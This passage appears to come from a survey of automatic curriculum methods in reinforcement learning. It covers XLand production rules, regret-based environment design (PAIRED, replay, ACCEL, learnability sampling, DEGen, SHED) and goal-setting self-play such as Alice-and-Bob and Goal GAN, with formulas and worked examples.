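An XLand goal depends only on the current state of the world, so it can't require one thing to happen before another. Objects in XLand also can't turn into other objects. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, addressed both limits with *production rules*. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition holds, the objects in it disappear and others take their place. The program can hide the rules from the player, fully or partly.

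In one XLand test task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at the start. The task has two hidden rules. One creates the cube when the right objects meet, and the other destroys objects that the player needs. The player can only find out which is which by trying, so skill can't guarantee success on the first attempt.

For training, the program draws a goal at random and builds a chain of one to four rules that leads to it. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules that use up useful objects. To allow for this complexity, the designers simplified each goal to a single relation or its negation and dropped the relations that involve floors. The rules and goals allow at least 10^40 tasks, from which Bauer and colleagues sampled a pool of 25 billion.

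The agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), attempts the same task in several consecutive trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed, so any improvement between trials comes from what it remembers. Given more trials, it improved on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator.

Bauer and colleagues compared two automatic curricula with uniform sampling. One adapts XLand's filter and compares the agent with a player that does nothing. The other trains only on an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, replacing the lowest-scoring task whenever a new one scores higher. Both did much better than uniform sampling, and the archive did best, especially over many trials. With either method, the training tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither aims for complexity.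 The researchers trained each method once, which they justify by the small differences they saw between repeated runs.

In the comparison with people, 100 players practised on 23 tasks and then attempted 30 hand-written ones. The median scores of the players and AdA rose at a similar pace as the number of trials increased. This is good evidence that AdA adapts within minutes, as people do, but it doesn't show that AdA learns as efficiently, because the agent had already trained for 100 billion steps. The players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

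AdA failed a few tasks that human players could solve. One requires using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. Showing AdA a human demonstration first helped on some tasks but couldn't make up for what the training distribution lacked. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million from the same generator, most clearly on the harder tests.

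### Physics puzzles and paired tasks

Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues released in 2024, keeps the goal fixed and varies the physical setup. Its levels consist of two-dimensional circles and polygons that the generator can connect with joints and equip with motors or thrusters. The agent always has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Depending on how the shapes fit together, this can mean walking, grasping or landing a craft. A trained agent solved some unfamiliar levels that people had designed. Matthews and colleagues had to write a fast physics engine, but they didn't need a language for goals. However, the agent never has to read an instruction, and every goal has to be expressed through shapes touching.

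Furelos-Blanco and colleagues vary the task and the level together. If a program draws an instruction and a level separately, it may ask the agent to open a red door in a level with no doors, a mismatch that a fixed task mostly avoids. XLand's designers dealt with this by altering the world so that everything a game mentions is present in the playable area. The game may still be unsolvable, because a key can be present but out of reach.

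In the ATLAS system, a task is a *reward machine*, a small diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the first stage ends when the agent faces a ball, and the agent gets its only point when it then faces a red square. This format can directly specify that one event must follow another, which XLand's original goals couldn't do.

ATLAS relies on regret to remove impossible pairs of level and task. If nobody can score on a problem, the best achievable score and the agent's score are both zero, so the regret, which is the gap between them, is also zero and there is no reason to keep the problem. One version also makes new problems by editing the level, the task or both. When the agent gets partway through a task, the program can turn the finished part into an easier problem, or create a new problem that starts where the agent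 stopped.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested this with levels of up to six rooms and tasks of up to five stages. They drew levels and tasks separately, so most pairs were impossible. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while the regret-based versions did far better on both sampled problems and 150 hand-written ones. One version began with one room, one object and one-stage tasks, and produced larger levels and longer tasks by editing. By the end, it performed about as well as the versions that started from the full range of problems.

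Starting small can therefore replace a good sampler, but the designers still had to supply the vocabulary by writing the code that recognises each event, such as a key lying next to a purple square. The program can't set a task that depends on an event they left out.

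## Choosing levels by regret: PAIRED and its successors

The regret rule in ATLAS goes back to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). In what they called *unsupervised environment design*, a developer describes an environment but leaves some of its features open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. An algorithm sets those features to suit the learner's current ability.

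### An environment with free parameters

Researchers usually describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which lists everything that determines what happens when an agent acts on incomplete information. Dennis and colleagues add one item to the list, a set Θ of free parameters, and call the result *underspecified*:

⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

The table explains the symbols, using their maze as the example.

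| Symbol | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | Turn or move forward |
| S | States of the world | Where the agent is and which way it faces |
| O | Observations | A 5-by-5 patch of squares and the agent's direction |
| Θ | Free parameters | Positions of the start, the goal and the walls |
| T | Probabilities of the next state, given the state, the action and the parameters | A wall stops the agent |
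| I | Rule that turns a state into an observation | The view covers only nearby squares |
| R | Reward | 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| γ | Discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | 0.995 |

Each setting θ in Θ defines a level. The score of a policy π on that level is U(π, θ) = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The parameters can change at every step, so θ can describe a series of pushes on a robot as well as a fixed layout.

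A method for designing environments is then a function Λ that takes the learner's current policy and returns a probability distribution over settings of θ. The learner trains on levels from that distribution, its policy changes, and Λ returns a new distribution.

### Random, worst-case and regret-based choice

Dennis and colleagues compare three such functions. Domain randomization gives every θ the same probability. *Minimax training* picks the θ on which the current policy π scores lowest. Their rule picks the θ with the highest regret, U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ), where π* is the best policy for that level. The scores below for three mazes are invented and ignore the discount.

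| Maze | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the goal is in plain view | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable: the goal is around several corners | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

Minimax training picks the impossible maze because the learner scores lowest there. The learner gains nothing from it, since every action leads to the same result. The regret rule picks the learnable maze, and random choice divides the training equally among the three.

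If the generator keeps raising regret and the learner keeps lowering it, training pushes towards a policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. This is *minimax regret*, a rule for decisions under uncertainty that Savage proposed in 1951. Dennis and colleagues show how it differs from maximizing the average. Suppose a cautious policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while five other policies each score 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. These five average 80, so uniformly random training favours them. But each has a regret of 100 on the level where it scores 0, and the cautious policy's regret never exceeds 25, so minimax regret picks the cautious policy.

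Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread of scores within each group. Their own maze reward doesn't meet the second condition. Successes score from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. If an episode allows 250 steps, for example, solving a maze that needs at least 200 of them earns at most 0.28, so failing it gives a regret of at most 0.28. Spending 100 steps on a maze that needs 10 gives a regret of 0.32. In these mazes, minimax regret can therefore select a fast agent that fails long mazes over a slow one that solves every maze.

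### How PAIRED estimates regret

Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly generated maze, so PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it by training a second agent. It uses three networks, all starting with random weights. The *protagonist* is the agent the researchers want to train, the *antagonist* is the second agent, and the *adversary* builds the levels. Each round has four steps.

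1. The adversary builds a maze on a 13-by-13 board, one object at a time. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. Its inputs are the whole board and some random numbers, which allow it to produce varied mazes.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the maze.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
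4. All three networks get a reinforcement learning update. The adversary and the antagonist train to raise the estimate, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

Suppose the antagonist scores 0, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, and the protagonist scores 0, 0, 0.28 and 0. The antagonist's best score is 0.82 and the protagonist's average is 0.07, so the estimated regret is 0.75. If walls surrounded the goal, both agents would score 0 every time and the adversary's reward would be 0. The estimate can be positive even for two equally good agents. If both score 0.8 in half their episodes and 0 in the rest, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This is reasonable because one episode with a score of 0.8 shows that 0.8 is achievable.

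The antagonist gets a higher reward for reaching the maze's goal in fewer steps, so the adversary gets its highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist can solve such mazes, only harder ones produce regret, so the mazes become more complex without a preset schedule.

### The equilibrium result

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches a Nash equilibrium, and if the adversary and the antagonist together form the best possible response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player that gains whatever the protagonist loses in regret, so the game is zero-sum. At an equilibrium of such a game, the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret its opponent can cause.

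Neither condition is certain to hold. Training several networks against each other may never converge, and the adversary and the antagonist are separate networks that may fail to coordinate. Dennis and colleagues prove only that, at an equilibrium without coordination, the protagonist scores at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always bring the regret to zero by copying the antagonist, and the adversary would switch to any other level that gave positive regret. This guarantee is weak when the antagonist is weak, because it holds even if neither agent can solve a long maze.

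Dennis and colleagues also tried versions without a fixed antagonist, taking the higher score from whichever agent was currently best. These versions violate the coordination condition. They produced less complex mazes than PAIRED, and their agents transferred less well, though still better than agents from random or minimax training.

### Maze and robot experiments

Dennis and colleagues trained agents with each method five times and tested every agent ten times on each of several hand-built mazes it had never seen. All methods did well on mazes that differed only in the number of blocks. The success rates on the two hardest designs were as follows:

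| Test maze | Random levels | Minimax | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

During training, only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer routes to the goal. This result depended on how the adversary placed its blocks. In an alternative design, the adversary went over the board square by square and chose what to put on each. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average shortest route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the chosen design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent can score on those, so the regret is zero and the adversary has nothing to learn from.

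They also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot while an adversary applied extra forces to its joints. The limit on those forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. With PAIRED the task stayed feasible, and the robot later coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction.

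Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the maze comparison was uneven, because PAIRED's adversary could place 50 blocks and the random baseline used 25. When both methods had 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than random levels. Random mazes with 50 blocks contain enough structure to learn from, and agents trained on them solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps.

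### Searching and replaying instead of building

A trained adversary adapts slowly and can be unstable. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) had already introduced a way to find high-regret levels with less computation, though it didn't describe the method in terms of regret. The method needs only an environment that builds the same level whenever it gets the same random seed. At the start of each episode, the program either draws a new level or replays an old one, and it replays the more promising levels more often.

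The program judges how promising a level is by the errors of the agent's *value function*, the part of its network that predicts how much reward is still to come. After each episode, the program averages the size of these errors over all the steps. The errors are small on levels the agent has mastered. They are also small on levels that are far too hard, because the agent fails every time and soon predicts the failure correctly. They are largest on levels the agent has only begun to solve, where the outcome still varies.

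These scores go out of date as the agent changes, so the program also favours levels that it hasn't used for a long time. The probability of replaying a level is

P = (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C,

where P_S depends on the level's rank by score, P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since its last use, and ρ sets the balance. In this invented example with three levels, ρ is 0.2, and P_S is proportional to 1 divided by the rank.

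| Rank by score | Episodes since last use | P_S | P_C | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The third level gets almost the same chance as the second because its score is older. Replay significantly improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Combined with the previous leading method, which altered the images the agent sees, replay raised test scores by 76 percent over the standard baseline.

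### Robust replay

Jiang and colleagues (2021) connected replay to regret by treating the random generator and the replay rule as two teachers that take turns training one learner. If the replay teacher picks the levels with the highest regret, the learner at equilibrium comes close to a minimax regret policy. Its worst-case regret is at most 2 × (B⁺ − B⁻) × (1 − p) above the optimum, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible scores and p is the share of training on replayed levels.

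If scores run from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.2 with 90 percent replay. With 50 percent replay it is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. It reaches 0 only with 100 percent replay. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained the agent only on replayed levels in the robust version. The agent still plays each new level once so that the program can score it, but its weights don't change, so it trains on less data.

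They also replaced the old score, which counts errors in both directions, with two estimates of regret. *Positive value loss* averages only the errors in which the episode went better than the value function predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* replaces the antagonist's score with the highest score the agent has ever reached on the level, then subtracts the value function's average prediction. If the highest score is 0.82 and the average prediction is 0.30, the estimate is 0.52.

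Jiang and colleagues ran each method ten times with 25 blocks and tested the agents on eight kinds of maze. The table gives the average test score after 250 million steps.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Random levels | 0.4 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.5 |
| Robust replay | 0.6 |

In this experiment, robust replay updated the agent's weights only half as often as ordinary replay. It scored 0.7 after 500 million steps, when the number of updates was equal. Both replay methods beat PAIRED's published results after 3 billion steps.

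The same thing happened in a car-racing game, where the generator draws a track by choosing up to 12 points for a smooth closed curve. Jiang and colleagues tested the drivers on 20 copies of Formula One circuits, which are too intricate for 12 points to describe. Robust replay did significantly better than ordinary replay while making half as many updates, and PAIRED did worse than training on random tracks. Giving PAIRED a store of levels to replay helped a good deal, but on the circuits it still did worse than training on random tracks.

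In these games, searching random levels for high regret worked better than training an adversary to build them, so PAIRED's objective was more useful than its adversary. The guarantee for robust replay, like PAIRED's, applies only at an equilibrium that training may never reach. Replay also can't select a level that the random generator never draws.

### ACCEL: editing promising levels

ACCEL keeps the replay store but makes new levels by altering the ones in it. After the agent trains on a high-regret level, the program makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent plays the new level without learning from it, and the program stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that small edits change regret only a little, so edited versions of a high-regret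 level will often have high regret too. ACCEL selects levels by estimated regret, whereas POET uses hand-set score limits.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms, and its mazes soon had more blocks and longer routes than those of any other method. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where episodes can last more than 5,000 steps, about ten times as long as in training. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53 percent of these mazes, those trained with replay solved 25 percent, and the other methods failed. The successful agents had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall, which always works in a maze whose walls are all connected.

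On the walker with all eight terrain parameters, ACCEL reached close to 75 percent of the maximum score on five test courses, nearly three times the score of the best alternative, robust replay. Most random courses in this space are too hard for a beginner, and Parker-Holder and colleagues think the other agents may have learned only to avoid falling. They also tested the effects of editing and of starting with simple levels separately. Editing helped in both environments, but on the walker the simple start mattered more. This fits Gilewicz and colleagues' finding that easy random terrain captures much of the benefit of a curriculum. A simple start isn't always available, since a game such as hide and seek may need a fairly elaborate level before it is easy to play.

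Regret can also guide the choice of opponent. MAESTRO, a system for two-player games described in Samvelyan's thesis, keeps a population of opponents and a separate store of high-regret levels for each. It searches over pairs of levels and opponents because the level and opponent that are each hardest on average may not make the hardest pair.

### What the regret estimates measure

The replay methods and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's own value function. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what these estimates correlate with. They took the best agent that replay had trained in JaxNav, where a simulated robot with a laser rangefinder drives to a goal. They then collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's regret estimates with how often the agent solved it.

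Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with whether the agent solved a level only some of the time, and a slight positive correlation with the success rate. That correlation should be negative, because when an episode can only succeed or fail, the regret on a solvable level is 1 minus the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to partial success, but so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Agents trained with these scores therefore spend much of their training on levels they can already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since an agent that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its score well.

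These measurements come from one agent in one environment, but another experiment supports the diagnosis. The researchers calculated regret exactly, as 1 − p, and drew only levels they knew were solvable. Training on the levels with the highest regret worked about as well as the best method in the study. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the formula failed, because an impossible level has p = 0 and so gets the highest possible score. Regret works as a training signal in this environment if something can separate hard levels from impossible ones. Even exact regret can mislead, though, when the learner cannot reduce it.

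Their alternative is the learnability score, p × (1 − p). In this table, an agent attempts five levels ten times each.

| Successes | p | Regret if the level is solvable, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula p(1 − p) as the chance of learning from a level multiplied by the benefit of doing so. An agent rewarded only at the goal learns mainly from its successes, which happen with probability p, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve. The product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. An impossible level scores 0 without a separate check for whether it can be solved.

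With the default settings, their method, Sampling for Learnability, draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current agent on each for 2,000 steps, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels, half from this store and half newly drawn at random, before the method builds a new store.

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how agents are tested. Hand-built mazes are an arbitrary sample and don't test the central claim that these methods make agents reliable in the worst case. So the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every level. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst and reported its success rate on those. The rerun matters because an agent may have done badly on some levels in the first round only by chance.

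In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods, including training on random levels, had about the same average success over the 10,000 levels, but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better on the worst ones. It also did clearly better on the worst levels in Minigrid, where most methods performed similarly on the hand-built mazes. In JaxNav with four robots, the regret-based methods did not beat training on random levels, but Sampling for Learnability did.

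The method requires every outcome to be either a success or a failure, and its tests used only deterministic environments. Running thousands of extra levels is practical only in a fast simulator. Like replay, the method depends on random draws to produce useful levels.

Other researchers have since adopted it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* chooses among its levels by learnability rather than by either of the two older estimates. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine learning research tasks, uses Sampling for Learnability as the starting code for its environment design tasks.

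### Levels that the agent has never solved

The first row of the table shows a serious problem with learnability. A level that the agent never solves scores 0, whether it is impossible or merely too hard for now. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection for tasks in which an agent has to stay safe under every feasible setting of the parameters. The difficult but feasible settings matter most in these tasks, and selecting levels by learnability removes them from training. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict which settings are feasible, which amounts to estimating the best achievable score directly.

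Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a similar weakness in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. Only the small fraction that require it to fetch the key first are worth practising. On hand-built mazes where the agent had to open the door, Sampling for Learnability did poorly, and replay with either of the two older estimates did extremely poorly.

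Their new estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, detects moments when the agent's prospects got worse. Suppose the value function predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze, rises to 0.8 when the agent reaches an open corridor near the goal, and falls to 0 as the agent wanders off and runs out of time. If the prediction of 0.8 was right, a score of at least 0.8 was achievable from the start, since the agent could have walked to that corridor and continued as usual. The regret at the start is then at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In practice, the estimate subtracts a mixture of the reward the agent went on to receive and the reward it still expected, then averages the result over the episode. Positive value loss counts only results that beat the prediction, so it tends to miss failures like this one.

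When the value function is too optimistic, the estimate can wrongly assign high regret to an impossible maze. Mead and colleagues deal with this by scoring any level the agent hasn't solved as 0. This brings back the problem with learnability in a milder form, because a hard level scores 0 until the agent solves it once. After that the estimate can rank it highly, whereas learnability stays low until the agent solves the level fairly often.

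Replay with the new estimate beat replay with the older ones in both the ordinary maze and the maze with the key. The random generator, the agent and the replay rule stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the older estimates had been limiting replay's performance.

### Building the level as the agent explores

The new estimate also made trained generators competitive again. PAIRED's adversary makes dozens of decisions before the agent moves, then receives a single reward for the whole maze. That reward can't be traced to particular blocks, some of which the agent may never have seen. In dynamic environment generation (DEGen), Mead and colleagues instead let the generator build only the squares that come into the agent's view, as the agent moves. The generator's reward for each group of squares is the regret that the agent accumulates before the next group appears, so the feedback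 is frequent and specific.

The researchers trained each method eight times. In the ordinary 13-by-13 maze, DEGen matched the replay methods by the end of training but was slower at first, and a generator that built the whole maze in advance did far worse than the others. In the maze with a key and a door, DEGen did best. When the researchers enlarged the training mazes to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, all the methods got worse, but DEGen kept a substantial lead over replay and ACCEL, even though both used the new estimate. In a larger maze, a random draw is less likely to put the door where it blocks the only route.

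The comparison counts the agent's training updates but leaves out the time spent training the generator, which makes DEGen take about four times as long. Replay does as well in the ordinary maze, so the extra time brings little benefit there. DEGen's lead is more convincing on the larger mazes, but the experiments don't show what replay would have achieved with four times as much training. DEGen also requires a simple correspondence between the parts of a level and what the agent sees, which is easy to provide on a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera.

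### Cheaper generators for many learners

All these methods assume that the learner can practise on as many levels as it needs. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, asked what a generator can do if each learner gets only 50 levels. Their system, SHED, trains a teacher that can be reused for new learners. It tests the learner on a fixed set of 10 to 15 levels, and the teacher uses the list of scores as a measure of the learner's ability when choosing the parameters of the next training level.

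The teacher's reward is the total improvement on the test levels minus a penalty for uneven improvement, and doesn't involve regret. Suppose there are three test levels and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If the learner gains 0.2 on each, there is no penalty and the reward is 0.6. If it gains 0.6 on one level and nothing on the others, the penalty is about 0.17 and the reward drops to about 0.43.

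The learner must train for a while after each of the teacher's decisions, so collecting real examples takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues therefore train a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to predict how a learner's test scores will change after practice on a given level. The teacher learns from these synthetic examples as well as real ones.

The experiments compared SHED with random levels, PAIRED and ACCEL on a lunar lander, the two-legged walker and a maze, with five runs each. SHED's learners did best on unseen levels in all three. SHED did worse without its diffusion model, so the synthetic examples helped. The short training put ACCEL at a disadvantage, because ACCEL needs time to turn simple levels into complex ones. Each learner got 1,000 training updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original walker experiment.

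SHED is also efficient only when it trains many learners. Its teacher first practises on 50 learners with 50 levels each, or 2,500 levels in all. If it then trains 10 new learners, the total is 300 levels per new learner, including that learner's own 50. With 100 new learners, it falls to 75. These figures leave out the test levels, which every learner attempts again after each training level. Li and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink when the teacher has many parameters to set. In the maze, they avoided that problem by letting the teacher choose only general features, such as size, while ChatGPT generated the layout.

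## Training one agent to set goals for another

PAIRED, the replay methods and SHED choose the environments an agent trains in, but the goal usually stays the same, such as reaching the end of a maze. In other methods, one network varies the goal by choosing a target state, such as one block standing on another, and a second network has to reach it.

### One policy for many goals

A *goal-conditioned* policy takes a goal as input along with the current situation, so the same network can walk to either side of a room, depending on the instruction. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a goal g as a set of states, namely every state s for which

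d(f(s), g) ≤ ε.

The function f picks out the features of the state that matter, d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal set, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of reaching the goal within the time limit.

One of their agents is a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", whose state consists of 41 numbers. The function f keeps only the two coordinates of the robot's centre of mass, and the tolerance is 0.5. If the goal is (3, 4), stopping at (3.3, 4.3) counts as success because it is 0.42 away, but stopping at (3.4, 4.4) doesn't because it is 0.57 away.

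This reward is easy to write, but a beginner with a distant goal never receives it. Florensa and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the distance from the goal, and the ant learned to stay still, much like the walker in front of a wide gap. The order of the goals therefore matters a lot, though less when the reward already gives steady guidance. In that case, a goal curriculum can even slightly hurt performance, according to *PPAAS* (2025), which applies goal-conditioned learning to circuit design.

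### Alice sets a task by doing it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one body two policies, which they named Alice and Bob. Alice acts first, perhaps by opening a door or switching off a light, and then chooses to stop. In the *reverse* game, Bob has to put everything back as it was. In the *repeat* game, the program resets the world and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. Their rewards are

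Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A),

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take. Here γ is only a scaling factor, which keeps these rewards about as large as those of the main task. Alice and Bob share a fixed number of steps, and if Bob fails, t_B is all the steps that Alice left. The table uses invented step counts, with the limit of 80 steps and the γ of 0.1 from one of the paper's experiments.

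| What happens | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is as quick as Alice | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Bob succeeds after a detour | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Bob fails a short task | 10 | 70 | 6.0 | −7.0 |
| Bob fails a longer task | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| Bob fails a very long task | 45 | 35 | 0 | −3.5 |

Alice earns the most from the shortest task that Bob can't do, so the tasks get harder as Bob improves, like PAIRED's mazes.

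A goal in the repeat game is feasible because Alice has just reached it from the same starting point. In a deterministic world, Bob could simply copy her moves. PAIRED's adversary, by contrast, has to learn not to build impossible mazes. The time limit can still stop Bob from finishing, since a task that took Alice 45 of the 80 steps leaves him only 35. But Alice earns no reward for such a task, because Bob can't use more steps than she did. In the reverse game, the goal may be impossible, since Alice may do something irreversible. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat game, because rolling back down is far easier than climbing up.

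They also argue that if neither side can improve alone, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn a reward by setting that route as a task and taking the fastest path herself. The argument assumes a finite, deterministic world, a separate table entry for every pair of states, and starting points that cover the whole world. Neural networks that learn by small adjustments lack this guarantee. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way.

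Bob alternated between these games and a target task with its own reward. In a grid world with a key, a door and a light switch, Alice's tasks at first involved no objects, then one, and later two or three. Bob learned the target task in far fewer attempts than an agent that practised only that task. An Alice that moved at random never used more than one object and helped Bob much less. The comparison doesn't count the self-play episodes, which is reasonable only if practice without an outside reward takes few resources.

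The benefit also depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the target. The target task always began in the dark, so Bob had to switch on the light. When 70 percent of the self-play episodes began with the light on, the reverse game worked well and the repeat game did poorly. Alice often turned the light off in those episodes, so Bob practised turning it back on in the reverse game and turning it off in the repeat game.

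### OpenAI's robot arm

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used self-play to supplement training on a target task. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained Bob only on Alice's goals, then tested it on tasks that people had designed (*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, 2021). Alice and Bob each control a simulated robot arm at a table. A goal is a position and orientation for every object, and Bob succeeds when all the objects are within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the goal.

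Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks, and the final arrangement becomes the goal. Bob starts from the same initial arrangement in a separate copy of the world. Alice can set up to five goals in an episode, each building on the last, so a tower of two blocks can lead to a tower of three. Bob gets no more turns in the episode after his first failure.

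Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal, one in which some object has moved and none has fallen off the table. It gets 5 more if Bob fails, and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the area the robot can reach and see. Bob gets 1 point for each object in place and 5 for completing the goal. With two blocks, if Bob places only one, Bob gets 1 point and Alice gets 6. If Bob places both, Bob gets 7 and Alice gets 1. Plappert and colleagues left out the original reward's comparison of step counts and found in a test that this made little difference.

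They also trained Bob on Alice's own movements. Whenever Bob fails, the program labels Alice's recording as a demonstration of how to reach that goal, and Bob trains to make the same moves more likely, alongside his ordinary reinforcement learning. The program ignores recordings of goals that Bob solved, because Alice may have reached them by accident and by a poor route. It also limits how far a single update can push Bob towards Alice's moves, since unlimited updates sometimes made training unstable.

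In experiments with one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, turn, lift and stack them without training on the test tasks. Plappert and colleagues also trained agents directly on a mixture of the four tasks, and these learned nothing without a curriculum. With a hand-designed curriculum that gradually increased the distance to the goal, they learned only to push and turn a single block. Even with a curriculum that combined all the hand-designed measures, they didn't learn to lift or stack.

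This large gap doesn't show that Alice's goals were the better curriculum, because the hand-designed curricula didn't include demonstrations. When the researchers removed Alice's demonstrations, Bob failed all the test tasks too. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of her goals from the value of her worked solutions. Self-play does provide both without any human demonstrations.

A larger version used 256 graphics processors instead of one and trained with up to ten objects of many shapes. Its tests included laying a table with a plate and cutlery, standing five dominoes in a curve, and solving a tangram puzzle, all with objects that Bob had never handled. Bob did reasonably well on many of the tests, each attempted 100 times, but struggled to trap rolling balls, assemble a rainbow from curved pieces, and stack more than three blocks in order. All of this happened in simulation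 because Bob must start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice, and that arrangement is hard to restore on a real table.

### Goal GAN: proposing goals without reaching them

Alice, who sets the goals, needs as much practice as Bob, who tries to reach them. Florensa and colleagues replaced Alice with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates goals and another learns to evaluate them. After each round of training, the program labels goals as intermediate in difficulty if the agent's success rate on them was between 0.1 and 0.9. The evaluating network learns to recognize these goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that the evaluating network classifies as intermediate. In the next round, two thirds of the goals come from the generator and one third from earlier rounds, so the agent doesn't forget how to reach the earlier goals.

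The agent tries most goals no more than four times, so in practice a goal falls within the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 if the agent has succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Training begins with the places that an untrained agent happens to reach, because most random goals would give it no reward.

Averaged over ten runs, the ant in a U-shaped maze learned faster with Goal GAN than with random goals, an older learning-progress method or asymmetric self-play. The published curves leave out Alice's practice, so self-play took at least twice as much practice as they show. Only about 20 percent of the goals in Goal GAN's training were of intermediate difficulty, but the agent learned nearly as fast as one trained only on such goals. Finding the goals for that second agent by trial and error took orders of magnitude more computation.

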